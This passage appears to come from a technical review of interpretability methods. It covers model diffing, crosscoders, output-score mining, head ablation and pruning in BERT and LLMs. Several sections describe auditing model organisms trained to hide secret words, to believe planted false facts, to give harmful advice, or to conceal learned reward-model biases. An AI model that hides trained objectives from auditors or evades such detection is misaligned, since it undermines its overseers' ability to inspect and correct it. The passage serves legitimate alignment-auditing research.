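To measure how much this reveals, they gave the tokens and the steered answers to an agent built on the language model GPT-5 and asked it to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A second language model, which was given the true purpose, graded the description from 1 to 5. The comparison agent received only unsteered answers to the same requests.

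| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Grade 2 requires identifying only the rough topic. For the false facts, grade 4 requires identifying about a quarter of them in general terms or a tenth exactly. The activation differences therefore reveal the subject of the training much more reliably than its details.

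Most of the 33 models had undergone low-rank training, but the result did not depend on it. Full fine-tuning left a slightly stronger trace. The agent also did about as well when the researchers subtracted the activations of the original base model instead of those of the model immediately before the narrow training, even though the difference then included all of the chat training.

### Overfitting to a constant topic

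Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. They tested this by running both models on the same text and replacing the fine-tuned activation with

h_ft − P(h_ft − h_base), where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

The matrix P keeps only the component along δ, so the edit restores the base model's value only in that direction. In three models fine-tuned on false facts, the edit raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents. On ordinary text, it lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, which is consistent with overfitting. It slightly raised the loss on ordinary text in Gemma 3 1B, but so did edits along comparison directions, probably because fine-tuning had moved that model further from its base.

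Varying the topic of the training data weakened the trace, as it should if the constant topic is the cause. The false-fact models had trained on 40,000 synthetic documents. Adding 4,000 passages of web text reduced the trace substantially, and with 80,000 the steered answers were hardly closer to the fine-tuning documents than unsteered ones. With equal amounts of synthetic and web text, no agent averaged above grade 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first 4,000 passages removed the trace but also made the model endorse the false facts less. The Qwen and Gemma models lost much less of what they had learned.

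### Why BERT seemed to change so little

These traces appear on text unrelated to the training, whereas Merchant and colleagues found that BERT fine-tuned on MNLI represented Wikipedia sentences much as before. Newer models also change little on unrelated text and considerably more on text from the task, so the size of the change does not explain the contrast. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations of 80 Taboo models, on a scale where 1 is the typical spread between neutral prompts in the original model. For the four models they studied, the median shift was between 0.09 and 0.18 on neutral prompts and between 0.26 and 0.72 on prompts that asked for the secret word.

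A small change can be easy to read from activation differences if it always points the same way, but the similarity scores used on BERT are poor at detecting such a change. For example, adding a constant vector of length 0.5 to token vectors of length 1, all perpendicular to it, changes every cosine similarity s to (s + 0.25) / 1.25. The new similarities are a linear function of the old ones, so their correlation is still 1 even though every token has moved. Centred kernel alignment subtracts the mean activation, so it ignores a constant shift in any direction. A high similarity score for BERT therefore does not rule out a trace like those in the newer models.

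The type of model may also matter. The first few tokens in a decoder have almost no preceding text to represent, which may make a constant shift easier to isolate there, whereas every token in BERT attends to the whole passage. This is at most part of the explanation, because later tokens in the decoders still carried some of the trace. Decoders also don't always show a clear trace. Minder and colleagues compared three base models with their chat versions and found little or no readable trace. Three image-and-text models trained on food, biomedical or satellite pictures, which were more varied than the synthetic documents, showed only a faint one.

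Narrow training data is the best-supported explanation, because the mixing experiments varied the data while keeping the model and method the same. The training objective probably contributes too. A constant shift towards baking words lowers the loss of a model trained to write baking documents, but a constant shift doesn't help a classifier tell entailment from contradiction. Fine-tuning on MNLI is therefore unlikely to produce one, however uniform its sentence pairs are. Averaging the activation differences in a fine-tuned BERT would test this directly, but none of the studies in this section included an encoder.

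### A shared dictionary for two models

An averaged difference is a single vector per position, so if fine-tuning taught the model two things, the vector mixes them. A crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once, can separate them. It describes a pair of activations with one short list of active dictionary entries, z, and reconstructs each model's activation using that model's own set of directions, as W_base z and W_ft z. An entry represents something the models share if its direction is about equally long in both sets, and something fine-tuning added or strengthened if its direction is much longer in the fine-tuned set.

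Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss narrow fine-tuning. Only a limited number of entries can be active at once, and training spends them on whatever reduces the reconstruction error most, which is the large amount the models have in common. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore reserved 20% of the dictionary for shared entries and added a second term to the loss:

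‖(h_ft − h_base) − (W_ft − W_base) z′‖²

Here z′ is the list with the shared entries set to zero, so only the remaining 80% of the entries can account for the difference between the models. To make the differences larger, the researchers had each model answer 100,000 general prompts and ran all the answers through both models.

They tried this on ten model organisms of the kinds Minder and colleagues had used, and examined the three entries in each that were most specific to fine-tuning. They counted a success when steering with an entry changed the model's behaviour as expected and the texts that most activated the entry were about the right subject. Their method succeeded on all ten models, and the best earlier crosscoder on six. In the Taboo model they found one entry for general caution and another for speaking in riddles. The models trained on bad advice also had two, one that increased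 harmful answers and one that controlled refusals. When they compared a model with an identical copy of itself, no entry stood out, so the extra loss term does not seem to produce false differences.

By default, the crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data, which an auditor might not have. Kassem and colleagues report that leaving that data out made no qualitative difference. A grader given only the crosscoder's results scored about as well as Minder and colleagues' best agents, except on the cat model, where steering on unrelated prompts had weak and inconsistent effects.

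### Output scores alone

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the models' output scores instead of their activations. At each position in a text, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. The researchers subtract the base model's scores from the fine-tuned model's, list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, and count how often each token appears on these lists across the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts. The two models must share a vocabulary, but the method does not require access to their inner layers.

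This worked better than activation differences on a Qwen model trained on the false baking facts, at every mixture up to two parts web text to one part synthetic documents. Mixing therefore weakens the trace without removing it, and some of its apparent disappearance was due to the method used to read it. The comparison covered one model and one topic, and it translated activation differences into tokens with a simpler method that Minder and colleagues had already found weaker than Patchscope.

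Kocher and colleagues ran a harder test on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false claims about what reward models (models that score answers during training) prefer, and had then been trained to hide them. They found tokens related to at least a third of the claims. "Chocolate" matched the claim that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate in them, and "Kotlin" matched a claim about code in that programming language. With Spanish and other non-English text, colour words ranked highest, matching a claim about colours in Spanish answers. These tokens suggest a claim's topic but don't identify the claim, so an auditor who saw "Kotlin" would not know that the claim concerned nullable types. Words as common as "math" and "population" also counted as matches.

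The method can also detect a style. For a Llama model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the top tokens were words like "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". So a training set with no single topic may still leave a readable trace if something else is constant across its examples.

### Differences in sentences

Token lists leave the reader to guess what connects the words. Blasi Núñez and colleagues instead turned activation differences into sentences with natural language autoencoders, which other researchers had already trained for four open models. In each autoencoder, one network writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both networks for an accurate reconstruction, so it requires no human labels.

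The networks had been trained only on whole activations, not on differences between them, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues first used word analogies to test whether subtraction worked. When they took activations at the words themselves and combined them as in "king − man + woman", the description included the expected fourth word 80–87% of the time. They then used the networks to describe the differences between Taboo models and their originals, and recovered the secret word for most of the models. The best positions were in the system prompt and the formatting tokens before the user's message. In a decoder, these activations are the same whatever the user writes, so an auditor could learn the secret without devising a question or having the model generate a word. However, "book" and "song" also appeared in the descriptions of models with other secrets.

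On three models trained on harmful advice, an agent averaged a grade of 2.67 with these descriptions and 3.55 with the method of Minder and colleagues. When it had neither but could send five prompts, it averaged 1.80. The descriptions usually opened with a genre, such as a blog article, and mentioned the subject only in passing. Further training on differences raised how often a Qwen model's descriptions named secret words that were not in that training, from 9.2% to 35.8%. For a Gemma model, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

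### From a readable trace to a cause

All four methods can reveal what a model was trained on without showing what produces its behaviour. In the Qwen and Gemma models, mixing web text into the training data brought the trace close to its baseline, but the models still endorsed most of the false facts. When Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated chats into the harmful advice, the trace weakened but the misalignment persisted. Some of the trace remained and may have contributed to the behaviour, but its strength is a poor indicator of how strong the behaviour is.

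Their edit along δ comes closer to testing necessity, but they measured its effect on the loss on the training documents. A model could become worse at predicting text about baking and still recommend 450°F. Steering is closer to a test of sufficiency, and the conditions were artificial because the researchers used the largest multiple of δ that kept the text coherent.

Kassem and colleagues went furthest by steering in both directions. Adding the baking entry to the original model, which had never seen the false documents, made it endorse the 450°F oven. Subtracting the harmful-advice entry from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned, but this had a smaller effect than adding it to the original models, so other parts of the network may also sustain the behaviour. Even a complete reversal would be hard to interpret, because subtracting a direction can push activations past their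 original values instead of just removing what fine-tuning added.

Diff Mining and the written descriptions do not involve intervening on the fine-tuned model. Kocher and colleagues found that mixing in web text often raised the scores of pornographic words as well, which was a real effect of the training but unrelated to the facts it was meant to teach. Researchers would have to intervene on the connections between heads and MLPs, as path patching does, to establish which of them carry a trace forward into an answer.

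## Switching off attention heads, neurons and layers

Ablation tests whether a trained model needs a particular part. The researcher switches that part off, changes nothing else, and measures how much performance falls. Most early studies ablated attention heads. BERT-base has only 144 of them, so a researcher can test them one at a time.

### Removing heads one at a time

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, gave each head h a mask variable ξₕ that multiplies its output. The attention block then adds

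Σₕ ξₕ Attₕ(x)

to a token's vector x. Setting ξₕ to 1 leaves the head as it was, and setting it to 0 removes it. They tested a BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI and a model that translates English into French. The translation model has an encoder that reads the English and a decoder that writes the French, with six layers each and 16 heads in every attention block.

Removing a single head from BERT seldom changed its accuracy much, and sometimes raised it. In the translation model's encoder, only 8 of the 96 heads made a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01) to the BLEU score when removed one at a time. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale of 0 to 100. For four of those eight heads, removal raised the score. About one head in 96 would pass the significance threshold by chance.

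Next they kept only one head in a layer, whichever did best alone, and left the other layers intact. Repeating this for each of BERT's 12 layers changed accuracy by between −0.96 and +0.10 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. But accuracy fell by more than half a point for four of the layers, and a score near 84% on the 9,815 validation examples has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a test comparing two such scores can easily miss a real loss of that size. The translation model had one clear exception, the last block through which the decoder attends to the encoder, where keeping one head lowered the BLEU score by 13.6 points out of 36.

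### How many heads can go

Heads that are dispensable one at a time may not be dispensable together, and 144 heads have far too many combinations to test. Michel and colleagues therefore ranked the heads by an importance score:

Iₕ = E |∂L(x)/∂ξₕ| = E |Attₕ(x)ᵀ ∂L(x)/∂Attₕ(x)|

Here L(x) is the loss on example x and E is the average over examples. The derivative estimates how much the loss would change if ξₕ moved slightly away from 1. By the chain rule, it equals the dot product of the head's output with the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, so one forward and one backward pass give the values for every head. The absolute value is taken before averaging because a head may help on some examples and hurt on others. If the derivative is +0.3 on one example and −0.3 on another, the plain average is zero but the score is 0.3. The paper also rescales the scores within each layer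 to a common size.

Michel and colleagues then removed heads 10% at a time, starting with the least important, without retraining. They could remove up to 40% of BERT's heads on MNLI and 20% of the translation model's with no noticeable loss, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. For BERT, the limit was higher on CoLA and MRPC (50%) and SST-2 (60%). They conclude that neither model can be reduced to one head in every layer without retraining or a substantial loss, even though the losses from the one-head-per-layer test add up to 3.3 points for BERT on MNLI across all 12 layers.

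In their review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) credit the same paper with showing that 70–90% of BERT's heads can be removed with little loss of performance, but that paper does not report this. Figures that high come from other kinds of experiments. For example, in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) gave each head a gate and trained the gates with a penalty on the number left open. This removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads (79%) in an English–Russian translation model, with a loss of only 0.15 BLEU.

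The 48 heads did not include those that connect the decoder to the encoder, which were the least expendable in Michel and colleagues' model. Removing more than 60% of these connecting heads ruined the translations, whereas removing 80% of the self-attention heads in either the encoder or the decoder still left a BLEU score of around 30.

The results of pruning BERT's heads depend heavily on whether the remaining weights can be updated. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (Livertovsky, Somin and Singer, 2026) compared several ways of choosing which heads to prune. Its unpruned BERT-base scored 84.2% on MNLI.

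| How the heads were chosen | Remaining weights retrained? | 47% of heads kept | 19% of heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution scores | No | 80.1% | 63.5% |
| Gates trained on a finished model | No | 81.0% | 72.5% |
| Gates and weights trained together | Yes | 82.8% | 81.2% |
| One head from each group of similar heads | Yes | 83.0% | 81.8% |

A BERT with a fifth of its heads can therefore perform MNLI nearly as well as the full model, but only after further training. The original fine-tuned model does use most of its heads, in the sense that its performance collapses without them.

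Heads become unequal in importance during training. Michel and colleagues repeated their pruning at successive stages of training a smaller German–English model. After one or two passes through the data, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed. From the tenth pass onward, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the original score.

### Gains from disabling attention

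Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads by setting all their attention weights to 1/L, where L is the number of input tokens. Each disabled head still passed on the average of the tokens' values but could no longer weight some tokens more than others. This tests whether BERT needs the head's learned attention pattern, and it disturbs the later layers less than removing the head's output would.

Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling some of BERT's attention heads improved its score on every task they tried. Disabling the best single head to remove added between 0.1 points (STS-B) and 1.2 points (MRPC). Disabling all 12 heads in the first layer added 3.2 points on RTE but lowered the scores on QNLI and MNLI by up to 0.2 points. They concluded that certain heads harm BERT's performance.

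The largest gains came on the smallest datasets. RTE has 277 validation examples, so a gain of 3.2 points is about nine more correct predictions, and 1.2 points of accuracy on MRPC's 408 examples is five. The reported gains are also the best of many attempts, measured on the same examples used to choose the head or layer. Suppose that disabling a head on MRPC has no systematic effect but changes the predictions for five borderline examples, each as likely to become right as wrong. All five would become right for one head in 32, or four or five of BERT's 144 heads, so the best head would gain 1.2 points by luck.

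The same reasoning applies to the 3.2 points on RTE. If disabling a layer changed the result on 30 examples, each equally likely to become right or wrong, the net change would have a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.5 examples, and the largest gain among 12 layers would average about nine examples. The number of examples that actually changed could be smaller, which would make chance a poorer explanation.

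Choosing the heads on half of the examples and scoring them on the other half would remove the selection effect. Michel and colleagues did something similar for their one-head test, choosing BERT's heads on 5,000 training examples, and the losses in performance hardly changed. Selection cannot explain another of Kovaleva and colleagues' findings, that disabling a random head on MRPC or RTE raised the score on average. However, all 144 heads were tested on the same few hundred examples. If flattening attention tends to push the model towards one label, and the model was predicting that label slightly too rarely on those examples, disabling most heads would raise the score.

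By contrast, the models fine-tuned on RTE and STS-B both relied on head 1 in layer 4 and head 12 in layer 2. Kovaleva and colleagues inspected the attention maps of these heads on random inputs and found high weights on words that occurred in both sentences. BERT therefore seems to judge both entailment and similarity partly by matching words. This is reasonable for STS-B, since sentences with the same words usually have similar meanings, but in RTE it resembles the shortcut that McCoy and colleagues found in MNLI. The agreement between two datasets makes chance less likely, but to establish that these heads carry the shortcut, a researcher would have to disable them on examples where matching words gives the wrong answer.

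### Duplicates and backup heads

Removing a head may not reduce accuracy even if the head contributes to every prediction, because other heads may have the same effect. In the earlier example, three heads each add 2 to a score. Suppose that is the score of the correct label, and the only other label always scores 0. The softmax then gives the correct label a probability of 99.8% with all three heads, 98.2% with two, 88.1% with one and 50% with none. Accuracy stays at 100% until the last head is removed, then falls to chance.

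The importance score also misses this duplication. With all three heads active, each scores only 0.005, because the model's prediction is already nearly certain. The scores add up to a predicted rise in loss of 0.015 if all three heads are removed, but the actual rise would be 0.69. Duplication like this can produce the pattern that Michel and colleagues saw, with little change as the first heads are removed and then a collapse.

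A layer may have duplicate heads because it has more than it needs. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studied a small attention model whose inputs contained a known number of hidden features. When H heads were trained on F features, roughly H − F heads could be removed without a significant loss, leaving about one per feature. Nobody knows how many features a BERT layer handles, so this is only a possible explanation for its spare heads.

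Later layers can also compensate for a missing head, because removing it changes their input. A later head may attend elsewhere when the relevant information is already present, but supply that information when it is missing. Kadem and Zheng describe such backup heads, which are active only under ablation. They make the removed head look dispensable even if it supplied the information in every ordinary run. BERT's normalisation may also help compensate by scaling up the remaining terms.

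Because of these interactions, there may be no single set of heads that a task requires. Livertovsky and colleagues pruned BERT-base on SST-5, a version of the film-review task with five grades of sentiment, and compared the heads kept by their grouping method with those kept when gates and weights trained together. In one run with 69 heads left, the two sets shared 36 heads, where about 33 would be expected by chance. With 26 heads left, they shared 11, where about 5 would be expected. Across all runs at these two sizes, the methods' average accuracies differed by less than three points.

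Ablation can also exaggerate a head's importance. Setting a head's output to zero may give later layers a vector unlike any they received in training, and Kadem and Zheng point out that the resulting failure may reveal little about what the head normally does. Replacing the output with its average over many inputs reduces this problem, but the average may still be wrong for an unusual input. According to work by Nam and colleagues, summarised in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025), a head's effect also varies with the input and with which other heads are active.

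### Redundant neurons and truncated networks

Attention heads hold only about a third of the parameters in BERT's layers, so redundancy among heads doesn't show how much of the rest is redundant. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) examined the 768 numbers in a token's vector, which they call neurons. BERT-base has 13 × 768 = 9,984 of them, with 768 from the embeddings and 768 from each of the 12 layers.

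One study grouped neurons whose activations rose and fell together, kept one at random from each group, and trained a new classifier on those. With about 15% of the neurons, average accuracy over 11 tasks was 88.2%, against 88.3% with all of them. The study then searched for the smallest set that was enough for each task, which was 10 neurons for QQP, 30 for MNLI and 320 for RTE. Accuracy with these smaller sets was 90.8% on QQP, against 91.2% with all 9,984 neurons, and 81.8% on MNLI, slightly higher than with the full set.

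Dalvi and colleagues removed neurons only from the input of the new classifier. The whole network still ran to produce the ten that were left, so these numbers do not mean that BERT could recognise matching questions with ten neurons. For the GLUE tasks they used fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning pushes the vectors of different labels apart, so it is unsurprising that a few neurons are enough to distinguish two labels. Like a probe, the experiment shows where the answer can be read, but it does not show where the model works it out.

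Dalvi and colleagues also trained a separate linear classifier on the CLS vector at each layer, which is equivalent to replacing all the layers above with that classifier.

| Highest layer kept | MNLI | SST-2 | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54.0% | 80.6% | 54.9% |
| 6 | 71.6% | 86.2% | 62.1% |
| 8 | 76.4% | 90.6% | 63.5% |
| 10 | 80.3% | 90.6% | 64.3% |
| 12 | 82.0% | 90.1% | 66.1% |

Sentiment can be read as well from layer 8 as from the top layer, but inference keeps improving through the last layers. Merchant and colleagues came close to full performance on MNLI with only the bottom three to six layers, but they removed the others before fine-tuning, so the lower layers could learn to do the task without them. Part of the gap may also arise because the CLS vector does not yet contain the relevant information from the other tokens at layer 3.

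### Skill neurons

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, looked for task knowledge in the MLPs. They define a neuron as one of the 3,072 hidden units in an MLP block. They used RoBERTa-base, which has the same design as BERT-base but different pretraining. They adapted it by prompt tuning, which freezes the model's weights and trains only a few vectors, called soft prompts, that precede the input.

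For a task with two labels, they computed a neuron's average activation on a soft prompt over the training set. They then treated the neuron as a classifier that predicts one label when its activation is above that average and the other when it is below. If Acc is the accuracy of this rule on validation data, the neuron's predictivity is

max(Acc, 1 − Acc)

The maximum gives equal credit to a neuron that is active for the opposite label. For each neuron, Wang and colleagues took the score from the best prompt vector, averaged it over five training runs, and called the neurons with the highest averages skill neurons. The best one for SST-2 reached 91.6% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the whole prompt-tuned model. For MNLI, which has three labels, a classifier using two neurons reached 74.7%, compared with 76.8% for the model.

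High predictivity shows only that the answer can be read from a neuron, so the researchers added random noise to the activations to test whether the model relies on them. Performance fell much further when they added noise to the most predictive neurons than to random ones. Neurons found on one sentiment dataset also mattered more for other sentiment datasets than for inference or topic classification.

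In a stronger test, they kept only the top 2% of MLP neurons active in the upper nine layers, fixed the others at their average activations, and tuned new prompts. Accuracy was 89.3% on SST-2 and 70.0% on MNLI, so a small fraction of these neurons supports most of the performance. But the attention heads and the first three layers remained intact and must have supplied much of the neurons' input.

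Wang and colleagues argue that skill neurons arise in pretraining, because prompt tuning leaves the weights unchanged and so cannot create them. The neurons found with prompt tuning also mattered when the researchers adapted the model by training small added layers or only the bias terms. But a neuron may need the right prompt before it predicts the label. With random, untuned prompts, the best neuron still reached 78.1% accuracy on SST-2, compared with 52.8% in a network with random weights. On MNLI, the corresponding neurons reached only 39.8%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The evidence that a skill existed before tuning is therefore good for sentiment but weak for inference. None of these experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, which can change the neurons themselves.

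### Five heads among a thousand

Larger models have too many heads to test one by one, since each test requires running the model on a whole set of questions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of tests by removing many heads at once. It studies six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions in general rather than fine-tuned on one task.

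Each test switches off a different random selection of the model's N heads. A table Φ records the selections, with a 1 where a test removed a head and a 0 where it did not, and y lists the resulting accuracies. The method then finds the effects x that minimise

‖y − (β₀ + Φx)‖² / 2M + λ‖x‖₁

where M is the number of tests and β₀ the baseline accuracy. The first term fits the observed accuracies. The second penalises the total size of the effects, which drives most of them to zero. The approach works if only a few heads matter and their effects roughly add up. In that case the number of tests has to grow only with k log(N/k) for k important heads, instead of with N.

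In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, 100 tests were enough to find five whose removal lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by an average of 40.6 points. The average on four general benchmarks fell by only 1.0 point. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the drop on GSM8K was 60.5 points. Another search removed the head whose loss lowered accuracy most, then retested all the others. It needed 5,120 tests and found five heads whose removal lowered Llama's accuracy by 55.4 points.

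Switching off the same five heads lowered Llama's score on short arithmetic questions by 60.2 points, so errors accumulating over the many steps of a GSM8K solution are not the main explanation for the drop on GSM8K. Such errors might still exaggerate the damage. If the chance of getting each of eight steps right fell from 98% to 90%, the chance of a correct solution would fall from 85% to 43%. Switching off just two of the heads lowered the GSM8K score by 35 points. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier found that one of these two heads attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second, which is a plausible explanation for the drop.

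Bair and colleagues describe larger models as more localised, but their mathematics results do not consistently fit that pattern. Removing five heads lowered the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 23.3 points and the 3-billion-parameter model's by 31.7. It is also uncertain which heads matter most. With 100 tests, the method found on average half of the top two heads and a third of the top five, as ranked by removing each head individually. It treats interactions between heads as noise, so it could miss duplicate heads whose effect appears only when all of them are removed.

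They also excluded what they call universal heads. Removing one such head from the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on programming and 38 on the general benchmarks, and often made the model repeat itself. Excluding these heads makes sense in a search for specialised ones, but mathematics also depends on them, so the five heads reported, though necessary, are not sufficient for it. In preliminary experiments, keeping only the specialised heads and removing most of the others gave poor results.

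This is compatible with the redundancy in BERT, because a model can have many dispensable heads and a few essential ones. Michel and colleagues removed the least important heads first, while Bair and colleagues looked for the most important ones.

### What a necessary head contributes

If a model fails at mathematics when an attention head is switched off, that head could be selecting the operation, carrying the numbers forward, or merely keeping the text coherent. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested such interpretations in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

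In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing five selected heads divided the probability of the correct answer by about 6.5 on questions about adding and subtracting clock times, and by at most 1.6 on any other type of question. Probes could read task information from these heads. Restoring the leading head's original activation over the question repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% when it was restored over the answer. This might suggest that the head supplies the rest of the model with information about which operation to perform.

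If the component carried the instruction to add, copying its activation from an addition question into a subtraction question should make the model add. The copy made the answer to the addition question about 3.4 times as probable, but a control copy between questions that required the same operation had a slightly larger effect, a factor of 3.8. The activation therefore carried some information about the original question, but not specifically the instruction to add.

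None of the heads that Quirke tested in this way passed. Removing another head seemed to damage only arithmetic, but further tests showed that it damaged other tasks too. That head acted mainly while the model was producing its answer. Quirke also measured the effect of every combination of the five heads selected for each type of question. In some sets, most of the effect came from one head, while in others it was spread over the group.

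The transfer tests covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, and their sensitivity is uncertain. As a check, Quirke added to Qwen's activations a direction known to represent a task. This raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The prompts in the tests on heads also explicitly asked for a different operation, so a head could carry information about an operation and still fail to override the one in the prompt.

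## Pruning a model and retraining what is left

Switching off part of a fine-tuned BERT tests what the model depends on. If researchers then retrain the remaining parts, they are testing whether those parts are enough to learn the task. The two tests can give very different results. When Livertovsky and colleagues kept a fifth of BERT's attention heads, the model did well on MNLI only after further training.

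### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Researchers could already delete more than 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy, but the small networks this produced learned poorly when trained from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that the starting weights were to blame. According to their hypothesis, a large, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's test accuracy when trained alone, in no more steps, provided it begins from its original starting values. If θ₀ stands for the starting parameters and m for a mask, some m with few ones exists such that training

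m ⊙ θ₀

works as well as training θ₀, where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

To find a winning ticket, they trained the full network, removed the smallest weights, reset the rest to their initial values in θ₀, and repeated the cycle. In small image classifiers, the winning tickets had at most 10–20% of the original weights. As a control, they kept the mask but drew new random starting values. In a network for handwritten digits with 21% of its weights left, the winning ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times as fast as this control and was half a percentage point more accurate. The mask alone therefore did not explain the ticket's success. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that the hypothesis holds broadly but nobody has found a practical way to identify the tickets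 before training.

The hypothesis means something different for fine-tuning, because BERT's starting weights, θ₀, come from a million steps of pretraining. A subnetwork that learns well may do so because of what pretraining stored in it. Only the new classifier's initial weights and the order of the examples are still mainly random. If only one small part of BERT could learn MNLI, that part would be a good candidate for where pretraining stored the relevant knowledge.

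### Good, random and bad subnetworks

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, looked for such parts in BERT-base on all nine GLUE tasks, with five random seeds for each. They fine-tuned the model and then pruned it in two ways. Magnitude pruning removed the smallest 10% of the weights at a time, from anywhere except the embeddings. Structured pruning removed whole heads and MLPs, ranked by Michel and colleagues' importance score, which they extended to MLPs. With both methods, they kept pruning as long as the model retained 90% of its original performance.

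They called the parts of the model that survived pruning the "good" subnetwork. For comparison, they drew a "random" subnetwork of the same size from the whole model and built a "bad" one from the parts that pruning had removed. They then reset each subnetwork to its pretrained weights and fine-tuned it again. The table gives the scores for four of the tasks, where 1 is perfect.

| Subnetwork after retraining | MNLI | QNLI | SST-2 | STS-B |
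|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Magnitude pruning: good | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Magnitude pruning: random | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Magnitude pruning: bad | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Structured pruning: good | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Structured pruning: random | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Structured pruning: bad | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

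With magnitude pruning, the good subnetworks scored close to the full model and the others scored lower, as the hypothesis predicts. With structured pruning, much of the difference disappeared after retraining. On MNLI, the bad subnetwork rose from 0.60 to 0.80 and the good one from 0.76 to 0.80. Heads and MLPs other than those the fine-tuned model depended on could therefore also learn the task. Prasanna and colleagues chose the subnetworks on the same validation examples they used for scoring, but this favours the good ones, so it cannot explain the tie.

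Averaged over the nine tasks, the bad structured subnetworks scored 0.67, about as well as GLUE's baselines built on older recurrent networks (0.66 and 0.68). A BERT of the same size with random starting weights averaged 0.52, and always choosing the most common label gives 0.42. The parts that pruning removes therefore still contain a good deal of what pretraining supplies. Retraining the bad subnetworks for twice as long did not improve their scores.

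However, the bad subnetworks also include some parts that survived pruning, because most of the good ones contain over half of the model. If 60% of the parts survive, only 40% are rejected, so a bad subnetwork of the same size must draw a third of its parts from those that survived.

A second experiment avoids this overlap. Prasanna and colleagues kept only the heads and MLPs that had survived with all five seeds, which for most tasks held 10–26% of the model's weights. They compared these "super-survivors" with equally small subnetworks made of the parts least likely to survive. After retraining, the two did nearly equally well on six of the nine tasks. On MNLI, for example, the super-survivors scored 0.76 and the others 0.77. But the super-survivors did much better on CoLA, the grammaticality task, where they scored 0.49 against 0.13, and on STS-B, where they scored 0.80 against 0.13. The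 paper's title is therefore too sweeping, since which parts remain matters a great deal for some tasks. Without retraining, the super-survivors scored 0.34 on MNLI, which is what guessing would give, so the parts that every run had kept were enough to learn the task but not to perform it without further training.

### Different heads with every seed

If the good heads contained the knowledge that a task needs, pruning should keep mostly the same heads whatever the seed. Prasanna and colleagues measured the agreement between the five runs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when runs agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was between 0.15 and 0.32, depending on the task. If each run kept half of the heads, two runs would agree about a given head 50% of the time by chance, and kappas in this range would correspond to agreement of about 58% to 66%.

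Agreement was so low because most heads had similarly low importance scores in any round of pruning, so small differences decided which heads to remove. The instability may arise because different seeds produce models that rely on different heads, or because a single fine-tuned model has many sets of heads that would serve equally well. Pruning the same fine-tuned model several times, with scores computed from different examples, would help separate these explanations.

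Whether a head survived also depended on what else was removed. When the researchers pruned only heads, keeping 22% of them was enough to stay above the threshold. When they also pruned MLPs, 49% of the heads and 75% of the MLPs remained. If each run had chosen at random at those rates, about 24% of the MLPs would have survived all five runs, compared with only 3% of the heads, so it is unremarkable for an MLP to survive all five.

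Surviving heads were also not especially likely to attend to linguistic structure. Prasanna and colleagues sorted attention maps into Kovaleva and colleagues' five patterns, of which only the heterogeneous one is likely to reflect much linguistic structure. The correlation between being a super-survivor and having this pattern was 0.015, or 0.025 when they accounted for the size of the vectors being averaged, since a large attention weight on a small vector has little effect. The test is crude, because a head that always attends to the previous word could help with grammar but would not count as heterogeneous. Similar tasks did not keep similar heads either. The heads kept for MRPC and QQP, both paraphrase tasks, had less in common than those kept for MRPC and MNLI.

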